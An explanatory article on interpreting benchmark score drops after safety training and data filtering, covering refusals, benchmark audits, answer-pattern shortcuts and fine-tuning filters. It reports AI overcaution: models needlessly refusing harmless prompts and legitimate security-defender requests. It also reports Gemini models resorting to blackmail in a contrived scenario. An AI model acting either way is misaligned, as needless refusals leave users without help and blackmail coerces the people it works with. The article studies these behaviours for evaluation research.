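$$74 - 80 = \underbrace{(0 - 7)}_{\text{refused items}} + \underbrace{(74 - 73)}_{\text{answered items}} = -6$$

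The refusals lowered the score by seven points, and the model gained one point on the questions it answered. A developer who saw only the net six-point drop might spend weeks trying to restore skills the model had never lost.

The safer model lost seven points on questions it refused to answer, but it may also have forgotten some of those answers. To check, the developer can compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, or weaken its tendency to refuse and ask again. If the model then gets five of the seven right, it had withheld those five answers and had probably forgotten the other two. These checks work best for factual questions. On a hard mathematics problem, a model that has to choose an option immediately can't write out its working, so it may fail even if it still has the skill.

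Refusals are also easy to miscount. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) reports 416 replies from a safety-trained model that the scoring program could not read. In 146 of them the model had named an option, but the program didn't recognise a letter joined directly to Korean script. An evaluator who counted all 416 replies as refusals would have overestimated the model's caution.

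Refusals sometimes explain almost none of a drop in score. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, with a version that introduces the training examples in stages. Over three runs for each of three models, the staged version lowered MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points relative to standard DPO. The models refused at most 1.6 percent of the time on XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous ("how do I kill a Python process?"). A model that answers these would hardly refuse questions about law or geography, so the lower MMLU scores probably reflect a real loss of ability.

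### Comparing the same questions

Many evaluators handle refusals by reporting accuracy only on the questions a model answered. In the 100-item example, this gives the original model 80 percent and the safer model 74 out of 90, or 82.2 percent, an apparent improvement of 2.2 points. But the original model got 81.1 percent of those 90 questions right, so half of the improvement came from leaving out ten questions that were harder than average. With this method, a model could score 100 percent by answering one easy question and refusing the rest.

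Han's study used KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias in which a short text describes two people and a question asks which of them did something. In the ambiguous half of the test, the text doesn't say, so the correct reply is "unknown". An answer counts as stereotyped if it names the person a stereotype would suggest. Han trained a model with 27 billion weights to write in a different style, then trained it further on pairs of replies to discourage biased answers.

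Before the safety training, the model named a person in 1,620 of 8,139 ambiguous questions, and 1,397 of those answers (86.2 percent) were stereotyped. Afterwards it named a person in only 575, and 535 of those answers (93.0 percent) were stereotyped. The number of stereotyped answers fell by more than 60 percent, and only 11 of the 535 were on questions that the earlier model had declined to answer, so the higher percentage does not show that safety training made the model more prejudiced.

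Both models named a person on 564 of the questions. On these, the stereotyped share was 93.4 percent before safety training and 92.9 percent after, so the apparent increase disappears. This comparison is fairer, but it covers an unusual group of questions, those on which the model still named someone after training to discourage it. It can't show what the model would have answered on the rest.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, made the same correction when measuring harmful answers. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning off and on, and some replies ended without a final answer. Across all recorded answers, reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points. When they used only the prompts answered in both modes, the increase was 1.7 to 9.2 points. The correction made little difference here, but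 it was easy to make and its effect was hard to predict. Latif and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the model answered at all, because a missing answer is not the same as a successful refusal.

### Accurate knowledge behind a refusal

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for knowledge that models have but decline to express. They asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The models answered on the same scales as the people in the surveys, and the score for each answer was

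$$1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the national average, and $y_{\max}$ and $y_{\min}$ are the ends of the scale. If a model answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the national average is 2.1, it scores 0.90.

Models that had completed post-training refused to answer 29 sensitive questions, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, 23.9 percent of the time, and 47 harmless ones 12.4 percent of the time. Zahraei and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-32B, through three stages of post-training. Its refusals on the sensitive questions rose from 9.3 to 18.6 to 35.7 percent, while its score on the questions it answered went from 0.599 to 0.670 to 0.667. We would expect this score to fall if safety training had damaged the model's knowledge. But the model answered fewer questions at each stage, and it may have begun to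 refuse the ones it was worst at, which would raise its score on the rest and could hide some forgetting.

The study also looked at the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers at the moment it began to refuse. The answers the models were about to give scored 0.718 on average, against 0.690 for the answers they gave freely. The pattern held in 19 of the 23 post-trained models. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto, because the model seems to have an accurate answer that safety training stops it from giving.

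Here too, the two averages come from different questions. The models refused questions on homosexuality most often but were fairly accurate when they answered them. They readily answered questions on gender equality, but did so poorly. The mix of topics could therefore produce some of the difference. The difference in average scores did not replicate on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

The study's interventions are better evidence, because they change the model's behaviour without changing the question. Zahraei and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal. By strengthening or weakening it, they could move the refusal rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and when the model stopped refusing, it gave the answer its probabilities had favoured. They also copied internal activity from a question about a country for which the model answered into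 the same question about a country for which it refused. This changed the model's decision in 42 of 48 cases, while copying in the other direction changed it in 7 of 48. The copying experiment covered only eight questions in one model, but together the results are fairly convincing evidence that some refusals leave the underlying knowledge intact.

### When a refusal is a cost

A model that withholds a useful answer helps the person asking no more than one that never knew it. If the request is harmless and the model would have answered correctly, the refusal is a loss to the user, even though the developer may find it easier to fix than a forgotten skill. The loss is small if the user can rephrase the question and get an answer, and large if the user has an urgent problem and no other source of help.

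Computer security has many such users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refuse legitimate requests from network defenders, even when the defenders say they are authorised. An attack can continue while a defender looks for a model that will help. The study recommends measuring how often models refuse legitimate requests and how much this affects the user's work, since most safety tests only check whether models refuse harmful requests.

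Standard benchmarks can completely miss needless refusals. The 7-billion-weight model that Sun and colleagues trained lost only 0.7 points on their tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. But it refused 47.7 percent of harmless prompts on three tests designed to provoke needless refusals, up from 4.7 percent before safety training. Algebra and programming problems seldom sound dangerous, so an overcautious model rarely refuses them. The refusal tests, however, overstate the problem, because few ordinary requests sound so much like harmful ones. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to the safety training, needless refusals fell to 22.3 percent, but safe replies to harmful requests also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1 percent.

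Other refusals do no harm or even help. The training is meant to make the model decline questions such as how to enhance a pathogen. On the ambiguous questions in KoBBQ, declining to name anyone is the correct answer. A refusal can also replace a mistake. In the 100-item example, the original model got three of the ten refused items wrong, and if those were questions about drug doses, a user might be better off without the answers. Scoring both refusals and wrong answers as zero hides this benefit.

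### Changes in style

A model's willingness to answer can shift even when the developer is trying to change something else. Before the safety training, Han had fine-tuned the Korean model on 519 examples to make its replies shorter and plainer. The median reply length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and nearly all the bullet points disappeared. Nothing in the examples concerned bias. To test whether the style had side effects, Han also trained models on the same prompts with long, unedited replies, with three training runs per version.

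The model named a person on the ambiguous questions more often after the style training (by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points) and less often after training on the unedited replies (by 1.4 to 1.6 points). Naming a person lowers the score on this half of the test. The two versions differed by 2.3 points on average, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 3.6. A developer who made replies shorter and added a safety intervention in the same update could therefore blame the safety intervention for a drop caused by the style.

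It isn't clear which feature of the short replies was responsible. When Han cut the unedited replies to the same length, the result fell in between, with an average change of −0.5 points, but the cuts also removed many of the replies' qualifications and questions to the user. A fourth version, with short replies that kept the qualifications, gave results from −2.5 to +1.7 points in three runs, which varied too much to show which feature mattered.

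The style training had a larger effect on financial advice. Korean industry rules call for certain warnings, for example that investors may lose their money. By the stricter of two automatic checks, the original model included the relevant warning in 27.6 percent of cases and the retrained model in 6.1 percent. The retrained model's shorter replies can explain most of this gap, which could otherwise be mistaken for a loss of knowledge about financial rules. When Han told both models how long their replies should be, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points for replies of 400 or 800 characters, and was too small to detect at 100 or 200. Han could not confirm from the records which model produced which replies in this part of the study, and says it needs repeating.

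### Filtering the fine-tuning data

Two studies in 2026 found that when post-training gives a model an unwanted trait, removing the fine-tuning examples that show the trait often doesn't fix the problem.

In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of the open model OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, using several methods, including asking another language model. They then removed the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained with the same number of examples removed at random.

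For most behaviours, removing the 10 percent of examples ranked highest for the behaviour worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10 percent did not make the model use such phrases less. Deleting the bold formatting from every example did not reduce bold type either. Training on programming problems alone produced most of the same behaviours. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned to imitate a typical AI assistant, including its habits, and that almost any fine-tuning on helpful answers brings out the whole character.

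Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples linked to it made the model refuse less, and training on programming problems alone did not produce it. This fits the finding by Xie and colleagues that ten examples can teach a model to refuse, and it is useful for developers who want to reduce needless refusals. The ranking methods also worked when the unwanted behaviour had a clear source. Training on reckless financial advice makes a model misbehave more generally. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Removing the 6,000 that another language model ranked worst lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 18.7 percent to zero, while removing examples at random lowered it only to 13.9 percent.

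Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, published in June 2026, reports a similar failure with more serious traits. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers.) Google's Gemini models sometimes denied that the year was 2026, and in a contrived scenario they sometimes resorted to blackmail. Both traits appeared when the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers written by another Gemini model, but they largely did not appear when other companies' models answered the same prompts.

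The team then looked for the prompts responsible and identified 734 for the confusion about dates, where an answer mentioned a date, and 540 for blackmail, where an answer involved playing a role. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with another model's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. A plausible explanation is that a replacement answer teaches the model what to do instead, while deletion leaves it without guidance on such prompts, so it follows milder versions of the trait in the remaining examples. The experiments don't establish this, and the team is still unsure which features of the data carry the traits.

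Neither study measured how much the filtering lowered scores on tests of knowledge or mathematics. But every deleted example also contained something useful, and Rosser and Lee saw signs of damage. With one filter, the training barely turned the model into an assistant. That filter had seemed to stop the model from citing ethical theories, but the model also scored like an untrained one on the other behaviours. Their fine-tuning was a simplified version of the full process, and even without filtering it produced a usable answer only about half the time, so a full-sized model might be damaged less.

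A developer can therefore delete a tenth of the fine-tuning data, see a benchmark score fall, and assume that removing the trait caused the loss when the trait is still there. Comparing the result with random deletion would reveal this. If the filter does no better than random deletion, replacing the answers is probably a better use of the developer's time than deleting more of them.

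## Auditing the questions: what benchmarks contain and reward

A developer whose model scores lower after training on filtered data may blame the benchmark. If the questions are public, as they are for many benchmarks, anyone can check this claim with a content audit. Auditors read the questions, label the bad ones and work out how much of the drop came from them.

### How a content audit works

An audit has four steps:

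1. Trace where the items came from. If the benchmark's makers copied a question from a textbook, the auditor can compare their answer key with the book.
2. Write down criteria for calling an item faulty, offensive, hazardous or sound, and apply them to every item or to a random sample. A faulty item has an unclear question or a wrong answer key, an offensive one contains abuse, and a hazardous one calls for dangerous knowledge. Some items will need two labels.
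3. Have two or more people label the same items separately, and report how often they agree.
4. Calculate both models' scores on each group of items.

Raw agreement is misleading when few items are bad. If two raters each flag 10 of 100 items at random, they will agree on about 82 of them, because they leave most items unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

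where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If these two raters agreed on 89 items, kappa would be $(0.89 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.39$, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The last step needs each model's answer to each item. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) includes every prompt and answer from tests of 25 models. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* gives the results of 150 models on each question in a test of truthfulness. An auditor can rescore these models without running them again. Both models' results in a comparison should come from the same collection, because Mai and Liang's scores differed by up to 5 points from those the models' developers had reported.

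### Errors in MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts first decided whether the question and its options were clear, and then whether exactly one option was correct and matched the answer key. They searched for each question's original source, but could overrule it if they thought it was wrong.

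Weighting subjects by size, the team estimates that 6.49 percent of MMLU's questions are faulty. The question or the options are unclear in 2.9 percent, more than one option is correct in 1.5 percent, the answer key is wrong in 1.4 percent, and no option is correct in 0.6 percent. Three raters labelled five of the worst subjects, and their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 0.96 in formal logic.

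A few subjects had far more errors than the rest. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 had a wrong answer in the key, possibly because of mistakes in copying them from a textbook. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became the first option, and the last option disappeared. Biology had only 5 faulty questions at high-school level and 2 at college level. This difference is another reason to keep virology separate from ordinary biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

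A model can score points on faulty questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60 percent on all the virology questions and 91 percent on the 43 sound ones, so it got about 39 sound questions right, and the other 21 or so of its 60 points came from faulty ones. It deserved some of those points, because a badly worded question can still have a right answer. But if a model lost points it had gained by matching a wrong answer key, it would be no worse at virology.

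Gema and colleagues also found that removing faulty questions changes the ranking of models. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models' scores were very close. With only 43 sound questions, one more correct answer adds 2.3 points, about the gap between first place and fifth.

Some of the rescored results are also inconsistent. GPT-4 is listed with 91 percent on all the human sexuality questions and 43 percent on the sound ones, which make up 83 percent of the sample. Even with every faulty question right, it could have scored at most 53 percent overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the opposite problem, with 37 percent overall and 94 percent on the sound questions. These scores probably come from different runs, and a safety filter may have blocked replies about sex in some of them. An auditor who doesn't check for withheld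 answers could easily mistake the resulting score gap for an effect of faulty questions.

Faulty questions are too rare in MMLU to explain most drops by themselves. For example, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the MMLU score from 44.9 to 43.2 percent. If the whole drop came from the 6.49 percent of questions that are faulty, the filtered model would have to score 26 points lower on them than the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model probably did no better on these questions than on the others, so the filtered model's score on them would have to be below 20 percent, which is worse than guessing. At least some of the drop almost certainly came from sound questions.

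Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so Gema and colleagues tested whether language models could find the faulty ones. Claude 3 Opus, given relevant Wikipedia passages, found 83 percent of them but also flagged many sound questions, so its F1 score was only 0.29. Newer models may well do better.

### Errors in HellaSwag

HellaSwag takes the beginnings of its short descriptions and their correct endings from ActivityNet video captions and the how-to site WikiHow. An early GPT model wrote three wrong endings for each beginning, and the makers tried to keep those that looked plausible to a language model but absurd to people.

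Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label faults in the 10,042 items that evaluators normally use. They told Claude which ending was marked correct, so the labels didn't depend on Claude solving the item. The table gives the percentage of items with each fault.

| Fault | All items | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical beginning | 39.7 | 95.7 | 12.9 |
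| Nonsensical beginning | 4.9 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Ungrammatical correct ending | 6.1 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| At least one nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5 | 71.1 | 90.9 |
| Claude disagrees with the answer key | 3.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Another ending is just as good | 21.1 | 31.3 | 16.3 |
| All endings are implausible | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.2 |

The wrong endings are meant to be absurd in context, so the 84.5 percent looks somewhat worse than it is. The 21.1 percent is also doubtful. A later version of the study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the labels and compared them with those of two people on 100 items. The two people chose the same best ending for 86 items, and Gemini agreed with one of them on 89 and the other on 95. But their lists of other endings that fitted equally well had almost nothing in common, and Chizhov and colleagues left this label out of their later analysis.

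Faults can raise a score as well as lower it. By the later labels, the small model Llama 3.2 1B scored 62 percent overall, 52 percent when the correct ending contained a typo or grammatical error, and 65 percent when a wrong ending did. The evaluators used cloze scoring, so an error made an ending less likely to be chosen. With this scoring, the larger model Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 84 percent overall to 79 percent on items with errors in the correct ending. When the evaluators instead showed it all four endings and asked for the number of the best one, it scored 92 percent overall and 93 percent on those items. A model trained only on carefully edited text would probably assign errors even lower probability, so it could lose points on HellaSwag even if its commonsense reasoning were no worse.

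The team also removed the beginnings and asked the models to choose among the endings alone. On average, 68 percent of the models' choices stayed the same, and the results were similar when meaningless filler text replaced the beginning. A model may use the beginning when it has one and still reach the same choice without it, so this result doesn't establish Chizhov and colleagues' conclusion that the question text plays no decisive role in about 68 percent of cases. The accuracies are easier to interpret. Without the beginning, Llama 3.2 1B got 47 percent right and Qwen 2.5 32B got 62 percent, so both kept about 60 percent of their score above chance.

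To make a cleaner test, the team removed items with ungrammatical text, a doubtful answer key, a nonsensical beginning, or a nonsensical correct ending. They also removed items whose endings differed too much in length and items that at least seven of ten models had solved without the beginning. The remaining 1,525 items, 15 percent of the original set, make up GoldenSwag. Without the beginnings, small models scored below chance on GoldenSwag, partly because the team had removed the items these models could solve that way.

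With the beginnings restored, small models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on the full benchmark, while larger ones scored higher. Removing bad items therefore widened the gap between small and larger models. An audit may likewise increase a score drop that a developer hoped it would eliminate.

### Offensive and hazardous questions

Few audits have looked for offensive or hazardous content in general benchmarks. In the checklist attached to their paper, Gema and colleagues answered no to whether they had discussed offensive content in their data. They explained that MMLU is based on public test questions and uses no personal data, which doesn't address whether any of the questions are offensive.

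Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, examined 30 papers that introduced benchmarks and 20 of the datasets. They found gender, religious and geographic biases in the questions, and only one of the papers reported measures to prevent such problems. These results don't show how many points the benchmarks award for offensive answers, because a benchmark's questions can be mostly about men or the United States without being offensive.

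The HellaSwag audit provides some of the only figures. Claude refused to label six of the 10,042 items, which Chizhov and colleagues found concerned building weapons, taking drugs and adult content. The later version of the audit added a label for serious ethical concerns, such as hate speech, illegal acts or harmful stereotypes. Two people checked 100 items and flagged fewer than 10. They agreed on 89, but their chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.41. The team also reviewed 20 of the items that Gemini had flagged for ethical concerns and judged 80 percent of those flags correct.

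This label doesn't record where in the item the offensive text is. A model trained on filtered data assigns offensive text a lower probability, so it is more likely to miss the item if that text is in the correct ending and more likely to get it right if the text is in a wrong one. An audit meant to explain a drop in scores would have to count these two kinds of items separately. Nobody appears to have published separate scores for a filtered and an unfiltered model on the offensive and inoffensive items of a general benchmark.

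### GPT-4chan and TruthfulQA

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on three and a half years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, where many users express racist and antisemitic views. On the model's documentation page, *GPT-4chan*, he reported that it significantly outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that is supposed to measure truthfulness.

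Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA* to test for imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because people often write them. They wrote questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tried these questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories.

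Larger models generally did worse on this test. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models are better at predicting what people write, including their superstitions.

Discarding questions that the largest GPT-3 got right must also have lowered its score. But GPT-J and the smaller GPT-Neo models showed the same trend, even though the researchers had not used them to select questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Odd wording is therefore unlikely to explain most of the trend.

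The benchmark has two formats. In the main one, the model writes an answer, and people judge whether it is true and whether it is informative. "No comment" counts as true, so a model that always gave this reply would have a perfect score for truthfulness. Refusal training can therefore raise this score. The best model tested gave true answers 58 percent of the time, but only 21 percent of its answers were both true and informative. The figures for a person were 94 and 87 percent. Because human judges are expensive, the researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to rate truthfulness, and it matched the human ratings 90 to 96 percent of the time.

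In the multiple-choice format, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to true and false answers. One version adds up the probabilities of all the true answers. Another includes only one true answer per question and counts the model as correct if it gives that answer the highest probability.

GPT-4chan scored 22.5 percent on the version with one true answer, just below the 22.6 percent expected from guessing. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, pointed out that GPT-J and GPT-3 also scored below chance. A model that has learned a misconception tends to pick the false answer, so it does worse than one that picks at random. Fine-tuning on 4chan may have made GPT-J forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. If this is right, as The Gradient argues, fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would raise its score even more, which would be easy to test.

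This explanation fits the multiple-choice result well. In that format, Lin, Hilton and Evans found GPT-J 12 percent less truthful than a related model with 125 million weights, so almost anything that made GPT-J worse at predicting ordinary text might have raised its score. The model could conceivably have learned from 4chan to treat some popular beliefs as doubtful, but a score no better than guessing is not evidence of that.

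GPT-4chan also scored higher when it wrote its own answers, and guessing among options can't explain this. The Gradient suggests that many of its replies may have been true but irrelevant to the question, which still counts as truthful. The model that rated the answers may also have been unreliable, because it probably wasn't trained on anything like GPT-4chan's replies. Having people read a sample of the replies and rate how informative they are would help decide between these explanations.

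Kilcher later said he had wanted to show that the benchmark was flawed. His result does show that a less toxic model can score lower without being less truthful. But an audit of the questions would probably have missed this, because two outside checkers disagreed with only 6 or 7 percent of the reference answers, and the questions don't reward abuse. GPT-4chan's advantage probably came from the scoring rules, so an auditor should also compare each score with the score for guessing and read some of the models' replies.

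### Splitting a drop by flagged items

Once an audit has labelled the items, the developer can calculate how much of a drop comes from each group. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, suppose the audit flags 80 as offensive or hazardous. The filtered model scores 25 points lower than the unfiltered one on the flagged items and 1 point lower on the other 920. The total drop is

$$0.08 \times 25 + 0.92 \times 1 = 2.92 \text{ points}$$

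The flagged items make up 8 percent of the benchmark but account for 2 of the 2.92 points lost, or 68 percent of the drop. That share alone does not show that problems with the benchmark caused two thirds of the drop.

The 68 percent figure is imprecise. If the two models disagree on 10 percent of the unflagged items, the 1-point drop on those items has a standard error of about 1 point. The true drop there could be zero or as large as 3 points. At 3 points, the flagged items' share of the total drop would fall to 42 percent.

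Even an exact figure wouldn't show whether the lost points were worth having. Any filter that works should lower scores mainly on the items an audit flags, because the filter and the audit cover much the same content. A filter that removes pages about poisons will probably lower scores on questions about poisons, including one about what to do for a child who has swallowed antifreeze. If the auditor flags items with the same word list the developer used for filtering, the drop will almost certainly be concentrated in the flagged items.

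On closer reading, 30 of the 80 flagged items might reward unwanted content and 50 might test legitimate knowledge, such as toxicology or recognising a slur. The filtered model gets 20 fewer flagged items right, and the table shows two ways those losses could be distributed. The losses on unflagged items are averages, so they need not be whole numbers.

| Items | Number | Net losses, case A | Net losses, case B |
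|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reward unwanted content | 30 | 16 | 4 |
| Flagged, test legitimate knowledge | 50 | 4 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 920 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of the drop from legitimate or unflagged items | | 45% | 86% |

In both cases, 68 percent of the drop comes from flagged items. But in case B, most of the drop is a loss of useful knowledge, so the developer would be wrong to dismiss it.

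Some tests contain offensive text because they measure whether a model can recognise it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) uses three collections of sentences, mostly from social media, in which the model has to identify the toxic, offensive or hateful ones. These make up between 11 and 38 percent of each collection. An audit that flagged all abusive text would flag these sentences too, even though the test depends on them. An audit that used a list of slurs would miss most of the hateful sentences in the hate-speech collection, because 87 percent of them are only implicitly hateful.

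### Deciding which answers deserve credit

A model should get no credit for matching a wrong answer key, whatever the subject. When the key is right, it helps to ask whether a competent person who had never read the unwanted material could answer the question. A doctor can know how to treat nerve-agent poisoning without having read how to make the agent. But predicting that a particular forum post ends in a racist joke mostly requires knowing what people on that forum are like.

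It also matters whether the model has to recognise abuse or produce it. Picking the slur out of four words is a useful skill for moderation, but continuing a rant with that slur usually isn't.

Questions that test hazardous knowledge need separate treatment. The unfiltered model's correct answers to them came from real knowledge, so a developer who meant to remove that knowledge can report the lower score as intended without calling the questions bad.

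When readers disagree about a flagged item, the developer could write an inoffensive version that requires the same knowledge, using Lin, Hilton and Evans' reworded questions as a model. If the filtered model misses the original but gets the new version right, it probably missed the original because of the unfamiliar style. If the filtered model misses both and the unfiltered model gets both right, the filtered model has probably lost the knowledge.

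These criteria leave a lot of room for judgement, so choosing or applying them after seeing the results can bias the comparison. Suppose a filter has no effect, and the two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 items by chance, 50 in each direction. The developer rereads only the 50 items that the filtered model lost and finds a reason to discard 10 of them. The filtered model now leads by 1 point. The 10 items may really be faulty, but the 50 items that the developer did not reread, where the filtered model did better, probably contain about as many faults.

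The developer can avoid this by labelling the items before scoring the models. If the scores are already known, the labellers should not know which model missed which items. Existing labels are safer still. Gema and colleagues published theirs in 2024, so they cannot have adapted them to the results of a later filter. But those labels cover only faulty questions. A developer who wants to argue that MMLU rewards offensive or hazardous answers would need new labels, and should publish them with the scores so that others can check each decision.

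## Points earned without the ability: answer patterns, leaked questions, guesses and cheating

Even when the questions are sound, a model can earn points without the ability they test. It may spot the right option by its length, remember the answer from a leaked copy of the test, make a lucky guess, or tamper with the scoring program. An audit of the questions won't reveal any of this.

### Answer patterns

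Question writers often word the right answer carefully so that nobody can dispute it, which tends to make it longer than the other options. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent, less than seven points above this rule, which requires no knowledge of biology.

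To find questions with such giveaways, the team showed three larger models the options without the question. The models picked the right option 50 to 55 percent of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, whereas three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20. The team set these 405 shortcut questions aside and tested its own models on the other 868.

It also made a cloze version, so that the models couldn't compare the options. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. Removing 197 of them left 1,076.

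The table gives accuracy in percent for the unfiltered model and for the models trained with the strong and the milder filter. The last two columns give the share of the above-chance score that each filter removed.

| Questions | No filter | Strong | Milder | Loss, strong | Loss, milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 46% | 42% |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 | 50% | 34% |
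| 868 other questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 42% | 50% |
| 1,076 cloze questions | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 100% | 84% |

The last two rows of scores come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the documentation page for the unfiltered model. The paper lists 34.7 percent for the strong filter on the 868 questions, but its other two scores for that filter imply about 35.6.

The strong filter lowered the score by 12.9 points on the full test and by 7.6 points on the 868 questions without shortcuts. The shortcut questions make up 32 percent of the test but account for about 60 percent of the drop. Removing text about pathogens shouldn't make a model worse at spotting the longest option, though, and the filter removed a similar share of the score above chance on both sets of questions. So the larger drop on the shortcut questions probably doesn't mean that the filter mostly removed test-taking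 tricks.

A better explanation is that some of the shortcuts require knowledge. One shortcut question asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. A model that knows some virology could infer the question from the options, then choose the only statement that fits. Cleaning the training data is meant to remove that ability. Some of the credit models get on the 405 questions therefore reflects knowledge and some doesn't, and discarding all the questions removes both kinds.

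The 868 questions aren't free of patterns either. The three models' overall scores imply that they got 27 to 34 percent of these right from the options alone. This is close to chance because the team had removed every question that all three answered correctly. Another model might find patterns that these three missed. This could be one reason the filtered models still scored about 35 percent on the 868 questions but close to 25 percent on the cloze version. Another possible reason is that recognising a correct answer is easier than producing it, so a model with partial knowledge does better when it can see the options.

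The question format can also change which safeguard looks better. Circuit breaking is further training that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It lowered the unfiltered model's score on the 868 questions to 29.5 percent, well below either filter's result. On the cloze version, the filters lowered the score further than circuit breaking, which brought it to 29.1 percent. Perhaps circuit breaking also disrupts a model's comparison of the options, while filtering leaves its test-taking habits intact.

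The clearest sign that WMDP scores reflect something besides knowledge came from an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They had another AI model rewrite biology papers with false facts, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. Since false papers can't teach correct facts, the team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the answers. If so, a filter that removes biology text can reduce this familiarity and so lower scores by some points that never reflected knowledge.

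Answer patterns also affect comparisons between different developers' models. Google's Gemma-3 4B scored 61.0 percent on the full test, eight points more than the unfiltered model, but both scored about 36 percent on the cloze version. A cloze score at chance is good evidence that a filter removed a lot of knowledge, but it doesn't prove that none is left, because cloze scores also depend on how the answers are worded.

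### Practice with the format

Answering multiple-choice questions is a small skill in itself, which a base model learns from the quizzes and exam papers in its training data. A filter that removes biology exams because they mention pathogens also removes some of the examples that teach this skill. The filtered model could then score lower on every multiple-choice test, including those on history, without knowing any less about the subjects tested.

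The unfiltered model's scores before and after its final phase of training suggest how much practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a score. That phase included 28.6 million documents of instructions and answers, many of them in multiple-choice form. The model's score on the 868 questions rose from 38.3 to 43.0 percent, while its cloze score rose only from 36.1 to 36.3 percent. If the model had mainly learned biology, its cloze score should have risen more. However, the final phase also contained many scientific papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

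O'Brien and colleagues ran a better test. They further trained the finished unfiltered model and the one with the milder filter on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training questions. They first removed any documents that their word list caught, so that this training wouldn't teach the biology that had been filtered out. If the filtered model had only lacked practice with multiple-choice questions, the training should have closed the gap.

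| Test | No filter, before | No filter, after | Milder filter, before | Milder filter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, 868 questions | 43.6 | 45.6 | 33.9 | 35.8 |
| MMLU | 45.7 | 43.6 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| Lambada | 51.9 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 61.7 |

Both models gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them grew only from 9.7 to 9.8 points. This is good evidence that the filtered model's lower score reflects missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format. Both models had already practiced a lot in the final phase, so the result may not apply to a developer whose filter removes most of the exam-like text.

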